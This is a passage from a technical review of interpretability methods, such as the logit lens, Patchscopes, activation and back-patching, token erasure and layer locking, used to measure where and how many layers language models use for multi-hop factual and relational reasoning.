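$$l_{\text{first}}(v, p) = \min\{\,l : s_l(v, p) \geq \tau\,\}$$

The score $s_l$ might be the probability that the logit lens assigns to a name, the accuracy of a probe, or whether a Patchscope's text contains the name. Suppose two readouts give the following probabilities for "Stevie Wonder" in the same forward pass:

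| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker readout | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Stronger readout | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.1, the first decodable layer is 12 for the weaker readout and 8 for the stronger one. With a threshold of 0.5, it is 16 for the weaker readout and 12 for the stronger one. The result for the same model therefore ranges from 8 to 16, depending on the readout and threshold. Plotting the whole curve avoids choosing a threshold, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* does this for the probabilities of the bridge entity and the answer.

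The first layer at which an answer is readable may also differ from the layer at which it settles. Belrose and colleagues define prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. If the right answer is the top prediction at layer 10, loses that place at layer 11 and regains it permanently at layer 20, it is first readable at layer 10 but its prediction depth is about 20. In Pythia 12B, examples learned later in training tended to have a greater prediction depth, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. So prediction depth follows how hard an example is for the model, but a hard example doesn't necessarily need a longer chain of dependent steps, since the layers might be accumulating weak evidence in parallel.

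Noise tends to make the first decodable layer too low, because that layer is defined as the earliest one at which the readout succeeds. If a readout had a 2% chance of producing the right entity by accident at each layer, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in the first ten layers about 18% of the time.

### The bridge entity first, then the answer

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the sequential picture for large pretrained models in *Hopping Too Late*. They built 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To remove shortcuts, they also gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the query if the model still answered Yoko Ono. They then compared queries a model answered correctly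 with ones it got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately.

They used Patchscopes at two positions, the last token of the first entity ("Imagine") and the last token of the prompt. They inserted the vector from each layer into every layer of the second run and generated three texts each time, so a 32-layer model produced 96 texts per vector. If any of these texts named the entity, the layer counted as decodable. The table gives the mean first decodable layer for correctly answered queries in four of the six models. The percentages are the shares of queries in which the readout found the entity at all.

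| Model | Bridge entity at the first entity | Bridge entity at the last token | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (40 layers) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
| Pythia 12B (36 layers) | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers identify John Lennon at the word "Imagine", the middle layers carry this information to the last token, and the later layers use it to find Yoko Ono.

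The layer in the first column is earlier than the layer in the third for all six models, as the sequential account predicts. At the last token itself, however, the answer became readable before the bridge entity in Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models. This doesn't refute the sequential account, because attention could bring information about Lennon from the word "Imagine" to the last token without his name ever becoming readable there. But the apparent order of the two hops does depend on which token one examines.

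The choice of readout changes the figures even more. Biran and colleagues also applied the output matrix to what each MLP adds to the last token, and recorded the layer where the predicted word first ranked highest. In Llama 3 70B this happened in 48% of the correct cases, at layer 68.0 on average, whereas Patchscopes found the answer at layer 30.7. The first method reads a single MLP's addition, while Patchscopes reads the whole residual stream. If each figure were taken as the layer where the second hop happens, the two estimates would differ by more than 37 layers.

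### Back-patching

If the model identifies the bridge entity too late, the layers that remain may not store the fact needed for the second hop. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They save the vector at one position after a later layer, run the same prompt again, and insert the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. For example, replacing the output of layer 5 with that of layer 20 in a 32-layer model sends the information through 20 layers and then another 27, which raises the available depth from 32 layers to 47 without changing any weights.

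Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position:

| Model | At the first entity | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These rates count a failure as corrected if *any* pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160, so some corrections could be accidental. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work. But the successes follow a pattern that accident alone would not explain. At the last token of the prompt, for instance, most came from moving a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones.

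In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, Serval (2026) tested how much of the improvement from back-patching depends on the content of the inserted vector. The test used two-hop questions about days of the week and SmolLM3, a 36-layer open-weight model that answers 96% of the one-hop versions correctly but only 36% of the two-hop ones. Ordinary back-patching had only a small and unstable advantage over inserting a vector from a different prompt, for example 36.7% against 29.0%. On this task, at least, much of the apparent repair comes from disturbing the computation rather than from giving the bridge result more layers.

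Even if back-patching does repair the second hop, that would not show what the model lacked. In the queries that Llama 3 70B got wrong, the bridge entity became readable at layer 29.2 on average, leaving about 50 layers. If the second hop failed for lack of layers, the remaining layers must have lacked the right fact, since there were plenty of them. Back-patching would help in that case because it returns the bridge entity to earlier layers that do store such facts.

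*Back Attention* (2025) builds a similar feedback path into the network. After an ordinary pass, a lower layer attends to the vectors that higher layers computed. A one-layer transformer with this addition learned faster than a plain one and needed 56.7% of the parameters of a two-layer transformer.

### Answers that become readable before the bridge entity

The sequential picture predicts that on longer questions the entities should become readable in the order of the hops. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops and a record of every intermediate answer. They used GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and kept only questions for which the model got the full question and each separate hop right. For Llama 3 this left 609 two-hop, 330 three-hop and 275 four-hop questions. They then applied Patchscopes in the same way as Biran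 and colleagues. The table compares the first bridge entity, read at the last token of the subject (the entity that the question names), with the final answer, read at the last token of the question:

| Model and hops | First bridge entity at the subject | Final answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 2 hops | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, 3 hops | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, 4 hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |
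| Llama 3 8B, 2 hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, 3 hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, 4 hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |

On four-hop questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable at layer 4.24 on average, earlier than the first bridge entity, which was readable at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. On these averages it occurs in only one of the six rows, although in Llama 3 the gap between the two columns shrinks steadily as the number of hops grows.

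To explain it, they propose that multi-hop answers come from recall followed by extraction. In the shallow layers, the MLPs recall many entities that the words so far make likely, including some that are several hops away. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the one that fits the question. The last token can draw on the whole question, so an answer may become likely there before the model has computed the intermediate steps. On this account, the hop-by-hop order in earlier studies is only the most common pattern of recall, and it is clearest in two-hop questions. Back-patching would work by strengthening weak recall in the shallow layers, so a successful back-patch does not favor the sequential account over this one.

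Averages like these are hard to compare because each covers only the questions in which the readout found that entity, so two averages in one row may come from different questions. For Llama 3, Liu and colleagues address this by comparing the two entities within each question where both were readable. The final answer came strictly earlier in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. The share clearly rises with the number of hops, but both entities were readable in only 116 of the 275 four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly. The answer therefore came first in about 81 questions, or 29% of the 275. The 37% for two-hop questions is surprising because the average layer for the bridge entity was more than five layers lower than that for the answer.

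Noise is a bigger concern. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes can produce random text for vectors from shallow layers, and that this text often names countries or cities that happen to match an entity in the chain. So they compared each text with the original question and kept only the most similar 10%, either across the whole dataset (the global filter) or for each question separately (the local filter). In Llama 3's four-hop questions, the answer still came first, but by 0.17 layers with the global filter and 0.78 with the local one, down from 1.37 without a filter. The local filter had a much larger effect in three-hop questions, where it moved the final answer at the subject's position from layer 2.63 to layer 6.79. If filtering can shift a result by four layers, an unfiltered gap of 1.37 layers is weak evidence about the order of computation. The question-by-question counts are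 better evidence for inversion, though false early matches could affect them too.

A direct association could also make the answer readable early without any reasoning. For example, if a question asks for the official language of the country where the singer of an English-titled song was born, "English" is a good guess from the wording alone. Checking that the model knows each single hop doesn't exclude such guesses, and Liu and colleagues did not apply a filter like the one that removed "The spouse of Imagine is". They regard these associations as part of the phenomenon and compare them to intuition.

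They also tested whether the model relies on this early recall. They added noise to the subject's embedding, saved the resulting activations, and inserted them one at a time into a clean run to measure how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, shallow activations at the last few tokens had a larger effect than those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the shallow activations at the last few tokens had a much smaller effect than those at the subject. Llama 3 is the model whose averages show the inversion, so its early readable answers seem to contribute little to its final output, which it may compute mainly by another route.

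### What the order of layers can establish

Later layers cannot affect earlier ones in a forward pass, so an answer present at layer 4 cannot depend on anything that first arises at layer 5. Layer-order inversion could therefore prove, in principle, that an early answer did not come from the bridge entity, but only if the bridge entity is absent from every position that the last token could have drawn on, in all the layers below. A readout that fails to find it at one position doesn't establish this. Even if the early answer was independent of the bridge entity, the final answer might still rely on a slower chain of steps that confirms or replaces the early one.

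The data from Biran and colleagues suggest roughly how often a readout misses information that is present. When a model outputs the right answer, that answer must be present at the last token by the final layer. Patchscopes found it in 71% to 86% of such cases, and so missed it in 14% to 29%. The bridge entity can't be checked this way, because a model might reach the right answer without it. The readout found the bridge entity at the first entity in only 49% of Llama 2 13B's correct answers. In the rest, the readout may have missed it or the model may not have used it.

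Finding the intermediate result at an earlier layer than the final result does not prove that the final result depends on it, either. In both versions of the toy network described earlier, a readout would find the intermediate result one layer before the final result, but layer 2 uses the intermediate result only in the serial version. Similarly, a language model could recall "John Lennon" at layer 9 and "Yoko Ono" at layer 14 through a separate, slower association.

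A readable result may have no effect on the output. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was readable at the first entity in 46% of the queries that the model answered correctly and in 46% of those it got wrong. Across the six models, the *correct answer* was readable at the last token in 33% to 65% of the failures. Belrose and colleagues describe a similar case with a different readout, the tuned lens. When prompts contained examples with wrong labels, the answers it recovered from the middle layers of three models were more accurate than the models' final answers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained a model on data where a linguistic property never varied, so the property was useless for the model's task. A probe could still recover the property from the model's vectors.

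A weak readout therefore tends to place the first decodable layer too late, because it misses early forms of the result, while a powerful one may place it too early, because it completes part of the computation itself. Even a perfect estimate would give only a location, not the number of dependent steps. In Llama 2 13B, for example, the roughly nine layers between the first appearance of the bridge entity and that of the answer might contain one lookup or many small parallel adjustments.

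### Controls

Control tasks measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn these labels by memorizing them. They define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

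On vectors from ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe identified real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random ones with 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because each word's identity is easier to recover from the first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

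Random labels can also test for other confounders. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which vectors from a written chain of thought will help a model when copied into a run without one. Vectors from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a vector's position in the chain. The control shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than their shuffled counterparts, so they had detected more than position.

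Control tasks work less well when the readout is a pretrained language model, as in Patchscopes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) trained such a readout on random part-of-speech labels, and it reached 74.5%, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. A control score that high would normally suggest that the readout had learned the task itself, but other tests in the same work had suggested that it depended heavily on the vectors it was given. For a Patchscope, a more suitable control is to insert vectors from unrelated prompts and count how often the generated text names the bridge entity anyway. The first decodable layer would then be the first at which the real vectors produce that name clearly more often than the unrelated ones do.

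Using questions without shortcuts makes it less likely that the answer became readable through a direct association. Biran and colleagues' filter removed about 14% of the queries for Llama 3 70B. It catches only associations strong enough to produce the answer when part of the question is missing, so weaker ones that only raise the answer's probability remain.

None of these controls shows that the model uses what the readout finds. Testing that requires changing the bridge entity and checking that the answer changes to match. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, do this by copying a vector from one question into another that shares neither hop. If the first asks for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" and the second for the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*, a successful copy should make the model answer the second with Stevie Wonder's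 birthplace. Neither original run gives that answer, and the model can reach it only by applying the second question's relation to the entity from the first. In a small transformer trained on made-up facts, the logit lens recovered the bridge entity 92.1% of the time at a stage when the model could not yet answer new two-hop questions. Copying the vector at that stage almost never produced the matching answer, and it began to work only once the model had learned to combine facts.

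## Patching to find when information moves between tokens

Copying a vector from one run into another shows whether later layers use the information in it. Researchers can repeat the copy at every token position and layer to map where the information that decides the answer is at each stage of a forward pass. The map helps them count dependent steps, because a model that combines facts from different parts of a prompt must first bring them to the same position, and only attention sublayers can move information between positions.

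### One position and one layer at a time

To build the map, experimenters restore the residual stream at one position and one layer at a time, and calculate the recovery score $R$ for each patch. A score of 0 means the patch restores none of the model's preference for the original answer, and 1 means it restores all of it. The score is the share of the alteration's effect on the logits that the patch reverses, so it is meaningless if the alteration hardly changes them. Curth and colleagues therefore use only prompts where the alteration changes the model's top prediction.

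The choice of metric affects the apparent timing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives an example from GPT-2 medium in which a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 becomes a jump in the probability of the answer. Plotting only the probability could suggest that the information arrived all at once. How the prompt is altered matters too. Some experimenters add random noise to the key words instead of replacing them. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with replaced words. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur with normal text, and they recommend replacing words.

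### Reading the two curves

Two positions matter most, the altered token and the final token, where the model predicts the answer. Restoring the altered token before the first layer always gives a score of 1, because it undoes the alteration. Restoring the final token after the last layer also gives 1, because the prediction depends on nothing else. What happens in between depends on the model. These invented scores are for a 12-layer network:

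| Layer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring the altered token | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restoring the final token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |

The first curve falls once information from the altered word has moved to other tokens, because restoring the word no longer corrects those tokens. The second rises as the information reaches the final token. In this example, the information starts to leave after layer 2 and has all arrived by layer 10, so the mixing spans about eight layers.

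The sum of the two scores roughly indicates the route the information takes, though the effects of two patches on the logits need not add. If the final token read the altered word directly, a little at a time, each patch would restore the part that the other missed, and the scores would add up to about 1 throughout. At layer 6 they add up to only 0.3, which suggests that most of the information is passing through other tokens. A score that stays high at the altered token is ambiguous, because it may mean that no token has read the word yet or that only the final token will, in a later layer.

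### Family stories of two to ten hops

Curth and colleagues used this method to test whether models use more layers for longer chains of reasoning. The test stories come from CLUTRR, a generator of puzzles about family relations. In a two-hop story, for example, Michael has a son named John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, so the model should complete the last sentence by saying that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories have 2 to 10 hops and no distracting details. Every answer is one of 14 relations that fit in a single token, so the model has to compute it in one forward pass. They tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families.

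Curth and colleagues first applied the logit lens to the final token of 100 stories for each number of hops. In every model, family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for all story lengths and stayed poor. In Phi-4-reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, it began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy on ten-hop stories fell from as high as 50% at intermediate layers to 10% at the last, where its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this may be partly because it was trained with a different prompt format.

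Patching takes far more compute than the logit lens because it needs a separate run for each relation, position and layer. A five-hop story of 50 tokens in a 40-layer model would take 10,000 runs. Curth and colleagues therefore patched fewer models and used about 30 stories per setting, or fewer when not enough predictions changed. In longer stories, information generally left the altered token at an earlier layer, especially when the altered relation was in the middle. It also began to reach the final token earlier on average. In pretrained GPT-2 Large, however, information left no earlier in longer stories and arrived later. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence from pretrained models as limited.

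The main patching results call for caution because every relation in their stories is a sibling relation except the altered one. The altered relation alone changes the kind of answer, however many hops the story has. A model could detect it instead of composing all the relations in turn, so the required depth may hardly grow with the number of hops. Longer stories also have more tokens that can attend to the altered word, which could by itself make the first curve fall earlier. When Curth and colleagues repeated the test with more varied family relations, information again left the altered token earlier in longer stories, but it no longer reached the final token earlier.

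The filter on predictions keeps a story whenever the top prediction changes, whether or not either prediction is right. The curves therefore show when information that influences the answer moves, but that information may not be part of a correct derivation.

### Models fine-tuned on the stories

Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories in two ways. Full fine-tuning updated every weight. LoRA left the original weights unchanged and trained small additional matrices, which were added only to the attention sublayers. Both methods rewarded only the final answer, and both produced models that solved new stories of the lengths they had trained on.

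| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the logit lens finds the answer | Similar for all story lengths | Later for longer stories, especially in larger models |
| Layers that mix information between tokens | About the same range as before training | Much more of the network |
| Longer stories | Mixing starts earlier and ends later | Mixing starts earlier and ends later |
| Stories of 11 to 15 hops | No loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |

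The fully fine-tuned models give the clearest evidence that used depth can grow with the length of a chain. In these models, relations also passed through intermediate family words before reaching the final token. Since the question comes at the end of the story, the models must have begun to combine relations before the question specified which two people to relate. In the LoRA models, less information passed through these intermediate words, and the earliest layers still processed each word mostly on its own.

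Full fine-tuning made GPT-2 Large much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 15.6 before fine-tuning, 15.7 after LoRA and above 1,000 after full fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may need some layers for general language processing, which leaves fewer for a long chain.

They also propose that fully fine-tuned models fail on stories of 11 to 15 hops because they already use all their layers on ten-hop stories. If so, the limit comes from the procedure these models learned, since LoRA models with the same number of layers handle the longer stories. But the longer stories may be easier than their length suggests, because the generator allows only three generations, so it fills long stories with siblings and may create shortcuts. Alternatively, full fine-tuning on so few examples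 may have produced rules that don't carry over to new lengths. Comparing models of different depths could help separate these explanations, because if a shortage of layers causes the failures, they should begin at longer stories in deeper models.

The fine-tuned models also exposed a weakness in the recovery score, whose curve for a single pair of prompts depends partly on which prompt counts as the original. In the sibling stories, restoring "brother" in a run with "uncle" worked much less well than restoring "uncle" in a run with "brother", even at the same position and layer. The models had learned to pay less attention to siblings, which rarely change the answer. Later tokens had already copied "uncle" by the time the experimenter restored "brother", but they had copied little from "brother", so restoring "uncle" had little to overwrite. This difference disappeared in the more varied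 stories.

### Erasing a token

Csordás and colleagues asked a related question with a different intervention, residual erasure. They replace the residual stream of one token at one layer with an uninformative vector, leave all the other tokens unchanged, and let the run continue. The uninformative vector is the average residual stream at that layer over many positions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The effect of erasing position $t$ at layer $l$ is

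$$E(t,l) = \max_{a}\ \lVert y_a - \bar{y}_a^{\,(t,l)} \rVert_2$$

where $y_a$ is the list of probabilities the model normally assigns at answer token $a$, and $\bar{y}_a^{\,(t,l)}$ is the list after the erasure. The last layer at which $E$ is clearly above zero is the last at which the model still needs anything from that token's position.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues found that all the tokens in an arithmetic problem mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and those belonging to later operations did not matter for longer. If the model computed $(3+4)\times 5$ one operation at a time, it couldn't use the 5 until it had added 3 and 4, so we would expect the 5 to matter until a later layer than the other two numbers. The pattern for a two-hop question was less clear, but the earlier tokens again mattered little in the second half of the layers. Llama 3.1 70B behaved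 the same way. The Qwen 3 models used the tokens until later layers, but how long a token mattered did not depend on how many operations came before it.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the models don't compose the results of successive operations. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a model could copy all the numbers to the final token at once and then do the operations there one after another. Erasing the original tokens after the copying would have no effect, even if the model still had all the operations left to do.

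Llama 3 8B seems to gather numbers in this way. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied sums of three numbers that the model has to answer immediately. They prevented the tokens from using information about one another in the first 15 layers, let the final token read the others in the next two, and then cut it off from them again. This restricted network still gave the right answer to 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. It can't add the first two numbers at an earlier token and pass on the total, so the model doesn't need to do that. The correct answer became readable at the final token around layer 24, about eight layers after the numbers arrived. Those layers might add all three numbers at once or add two and then the third, and neither erasure nor patching the earlier tokens can distinguish these possibilities.

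The same restricted network almost always failed when Mamidanna and colleagues put a sum of two numbers into a story about cookies or a line of Python code, though the full model solved nearly all of these problems. Two older models, Pythia and GPT-J, needed seven or eight layers to move the numbers in plain two-number sums, and even then the restricted networks lost much of their accuracy.

### Why the two studies partly disagree

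Curth and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to experimental control. Csordás and colleagues also calculated a depth score, a summary number discussed later, for questions with different numbers of hops and for math problems of different difficulty. They found no increase with either hops or difficulty. But the score averages over many positions in multi-token answers, so a difference confined to one token could disappear, and a difficulty rating only roughly indicates how many steps a problem requires. In the family stories, the experimenter sets the number of hops and measures the computation behind a single answer token.

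A check on the family stories supports this explanation. Curth and colleagues measured how large each layer's contribution to the residual stream was and how closely it pointed in the stream's existing direction, as Csordás and colleagues had done. In the pretrained models, these measures differed only slightly and inconsistently between short and long stories. The same models and stories had shown differences under the logit lens and patching, so the choice of measure accounts for at least part of the disagreement.

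The interventions also differ in how much they change. Replacing "brother" with "father" changes one fact and leaves an ordinary sentence. Replacing a number's vector with an average removes everything about it, including that it is a number, and may put the model in an unusual state, as noise does. Erasing the vector this way therefore finds the last layer at which the token matters for any reason, which could hide a difference in when the model uses the number's value.

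The results on fine-tuning are harder to reconcile. Csordás and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, and their summary measures suggested a large increase in depth. But when they examined individual problems, only the last one or two tokens before the answer had changed, and erasure showed no significant difference. They also tried training only on the answers, as Curth and colleagues did, and this made no difference either. However, they used a learning rate ten times lower, which may have preserved more of the original computation. Small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later operations, although this observation comes from inspecting four examples by hand. Together with the family stories, it suggests that training can teach a transformer to use more depth for longer chains, and that ordinary pretraining does so weakly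 at best.

### Tokens read before they are ready

The timing of transfers can also explain some wrong answers. Suppose a prompt says that John is going fishing and walks over to the bank, then asks whether he can make an ATM transaction. The model has to use "fishing" to interpret "bank" as a riverbank, then use that interpretation to answer the question. If information moves from "bank" to the question's tokens before the model has interpreted the word, those tokens may get the more common meaning. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) calls this a race condition, the computing term for parallel processes that give the wrong result when they finish in the wrong order.

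They tested the idea on ambiguous words, on countries whose capitals were renamed in the prompt, and on professions with gender stereotypes. To make the task harder, they inserted unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. Each item had two questions, one whose answer was yes and one whose answer was no. An item counted as correct only if the model got both right, so random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

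In Gemma 2 9B, relevant information seems to stop moving into the question's tokens around layer 20, near the middle of the network. The logit lens began to separate correct from incorrect answers at about that point. Lepori and colleagues then blocked attention in groups of five layers. Hiding the clue ("fishing") lowered accuracy and hiding the unrelated sentences raised it, but only in roughly the first half of the network. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the cutoff came near layer 10 of 26. This would leave only about half the layers for any processing of "bank" that the answer depends on.

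Patching supports the account more directly. When Lepori and colleagues took the vector for "bank" from a prompt without the unrelated sentences and inserted it at the same layer of the harder prompt, accuracy improved. Biran and colleagues' back-patching also helped, but that might be because it gives the word extra rounds of processing. So Lepori and colleagues also tried a frozen version, which holds the inserted vector constant until the layer it came from. The word then gets no extra processing, but later tokens can read the finished interpretation sooner. Accuracy rose by a similar amount, which suggests that timing was the main problem.

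The size of these improvements is less certain, because an item counted as repaired if any of many combinations of layers worked. On ambiguous words, this search produced a gain of more than 30 percentage points, but no single pair of layers came close to that. Random noise, with many attempts per item, helped only slightly, but the noise was only 1% or 5% of the vector's values, while back-patching replaces the whole vector. A vector from an unrelated prompt would be a stricter control. In Serval's test on days of the week, such a vector did almost as well as the real one.

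If the account is right, a model can lack usable depth even when it has plenty of layers. The layers after the cutoff can still improve the representation of "bank", but those improvements no longer affect the answer. Biran and colleagues proposed a different failure, in which the bridge entity reaches the final token but the remaining layers don't store the next fact.

### What a wide span can contain

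The number of layers between departure and arrival is not a count of dependent steps. Suppose information about one relation starts to leave its token at layer 10 and has all reached the final token by layer 20. At least three mechanisms could produce this:

- The final token reads the relation directly, with each layer adding a small part. This is one slow transfer.
- Several later tokens copy the relation at layer 10, and the final token reads these copies in different layers. The transfers run in parallel, and no path includes more than two.
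- The next relation's token combines the information with its own relation, the token after that combines the result with a third, and so on. This is a true chain, and its length grows with the number of relations.

Patching the tokens in between can help distinguish these cases. In the first case, patching them has no effect. In the second, they all begin to matter at about the same layer, and in the third, they do so one after another. But the third pattern would also appear if tokens passed the word "father" along unchanged, without composing any relations. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to show that the vectors along the way hold combined relations, for example by copying one into a different story, as Ye and colleagues did with two-hop questions.

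Some tasks allow more specific predictions. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to track the order of a few objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original activations at all positions up to a chosen token at one layer. If a model applied the rearrangements one at a time, information about the first would move forward one position per layer. If it combined them in pairs, as in the tree of additions described earlier, the distance would double with each layer. If it used a fully parallel method, the information would reach the end after a fixed number of layers, regardless of sequence length.

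The trained models showed the doubling pattern, and some combined it with a parallel shortcut that first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, though they caution that such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence for a particular algorithm. Their main model, Pythia 160M, has 12 layers, which is enough for the seven rounds needed to combine 100 rearrangements in pairs but far too few to apply the rearrangements one per layer. The experiment shows that the model learned a shallow method when a long chain could not fit, but does not show which method it would learn if both fit.

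## The smallest set of layers that still gives the answer

If information arrives ten layers after it departs, those layers may contain one dependent step or ten. Removing layers to see which ones the answer requires can help narrow this down. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) does this for single facts, using prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The paper looks for a minimal path, a set of layers that is enough to produce "German" but is no longer enough if any one of them is removed.

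They intervene only at the tokens of the name, because earlier work suggests that much of the recall happens there. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found that MLPs in the lower layers add many attributes of a person or thing to the vector at its name. Attention sublayers then extract the attribute needed to answer the question.

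### Locking and isolating

Let $O_\ell$ be the residual stream at the name's tokens after layer $\ell$. Locking copies this state into every later layer:

$$O_{\ell+k} \leftarrow O_\ell \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

If the experimenter locks the name after a given layer, the name's vectors stop changing, but the other tokens still go through all their layers and can read the name in each one. The end layer, $\ell_{\text{attr}}$, is the lowest layer after which the experimenter can lock the name and still get the right answer. Beyond it, the model doesn't need to process the name, though it may need to process other tokens.

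Isolating tests a chosen set of layers $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_k$. It requires a second run on a counterfactual prompt with a name of the same kind and length. In the example this is "Bill Gates", for whom the model answers "English". The input to layer $\ell$ at the name's tokens becomes

$$I_\ell \leftarrow \begin{cases} E_{\text{Merkel}} & \text{if } \ell = \alpha_1 \\ O_{\alpha_{i-1}} & \text{if } \ell = \alpha_i,\ i > 1 \\ I_\ell^{\text{Gates}} & \text{if } \ell < \alpha_k \text{ is not in the set} \end{cases}$$

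where $E_{\text{Merkel}}$ is the embedding, the vector with which the name enters the network. So Merkel's state passes only through the chosen layers, and the skipped ones process Gates. Tokens after the name can read it in every layer, and in the skipped layers they find Gates there. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need anything about Merkel from those layers.

### The search for Angela Merkel's mother tongue

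Locking places the end layer for this prompt at layer 9. The search then starts from Merkel's embedding and takes the longest jump that preserves the answer. A jump to layer 5 fails because the model answers "English", and layer 4 is the highest layer that works. From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8, and the path ends at layer 9.

In each of these tests, the layers above the latest chosen one run normally. The answer must be right both with and without a lock at the end layer. The search stops at the end layer, or earlier if locking after the latest chosen layer gives the right answer.

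The jump may have failed because layers 5 to 9 can't turn Merkel's embedding into a usable state, or because they do so too late to override the information about Gates already present in the later tokens' states. Hochman and colleagues checked for this kind of interference by repeating the whole experiment with each skipped layer given the most recent state on the path instead of a state from Gates. Average path lengths hardly changed (from 5.91 to 5.88 in one model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the other), so interference doesn't explain why the paths need several layers.

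### How long the paths are

The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, Hochman and colleagues took 2,000 prompts from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, using only facts that the model answered correctly with a single token. They ran a second search that could continue past the end layer to the top of the network. In the table, primary paths are the results of the original search, and alternative paths are the results of the second.

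| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Mean end layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |

Primary paths skip few layers. Llama's paths end at layer 4.61 on average. If the numbering starts at 0, as the figures imply, 5.61 layers are available to the average path, or 6.61 items with the embedding. The average path contains 5.91 items, so it skips 0.70 layers. The same calculation for Qwen gives 9.97 − 7.97 = 2.00. Both results match the average skips that Hochman and colleagues report. At least one layer is missing from 33.1% of Llama's paths and 78.6% of Qwen's, so about two-thirds of Llama's paths include every layer up to the one where they end. The Merkel example, with only three layers, is much sparser than a typical path.

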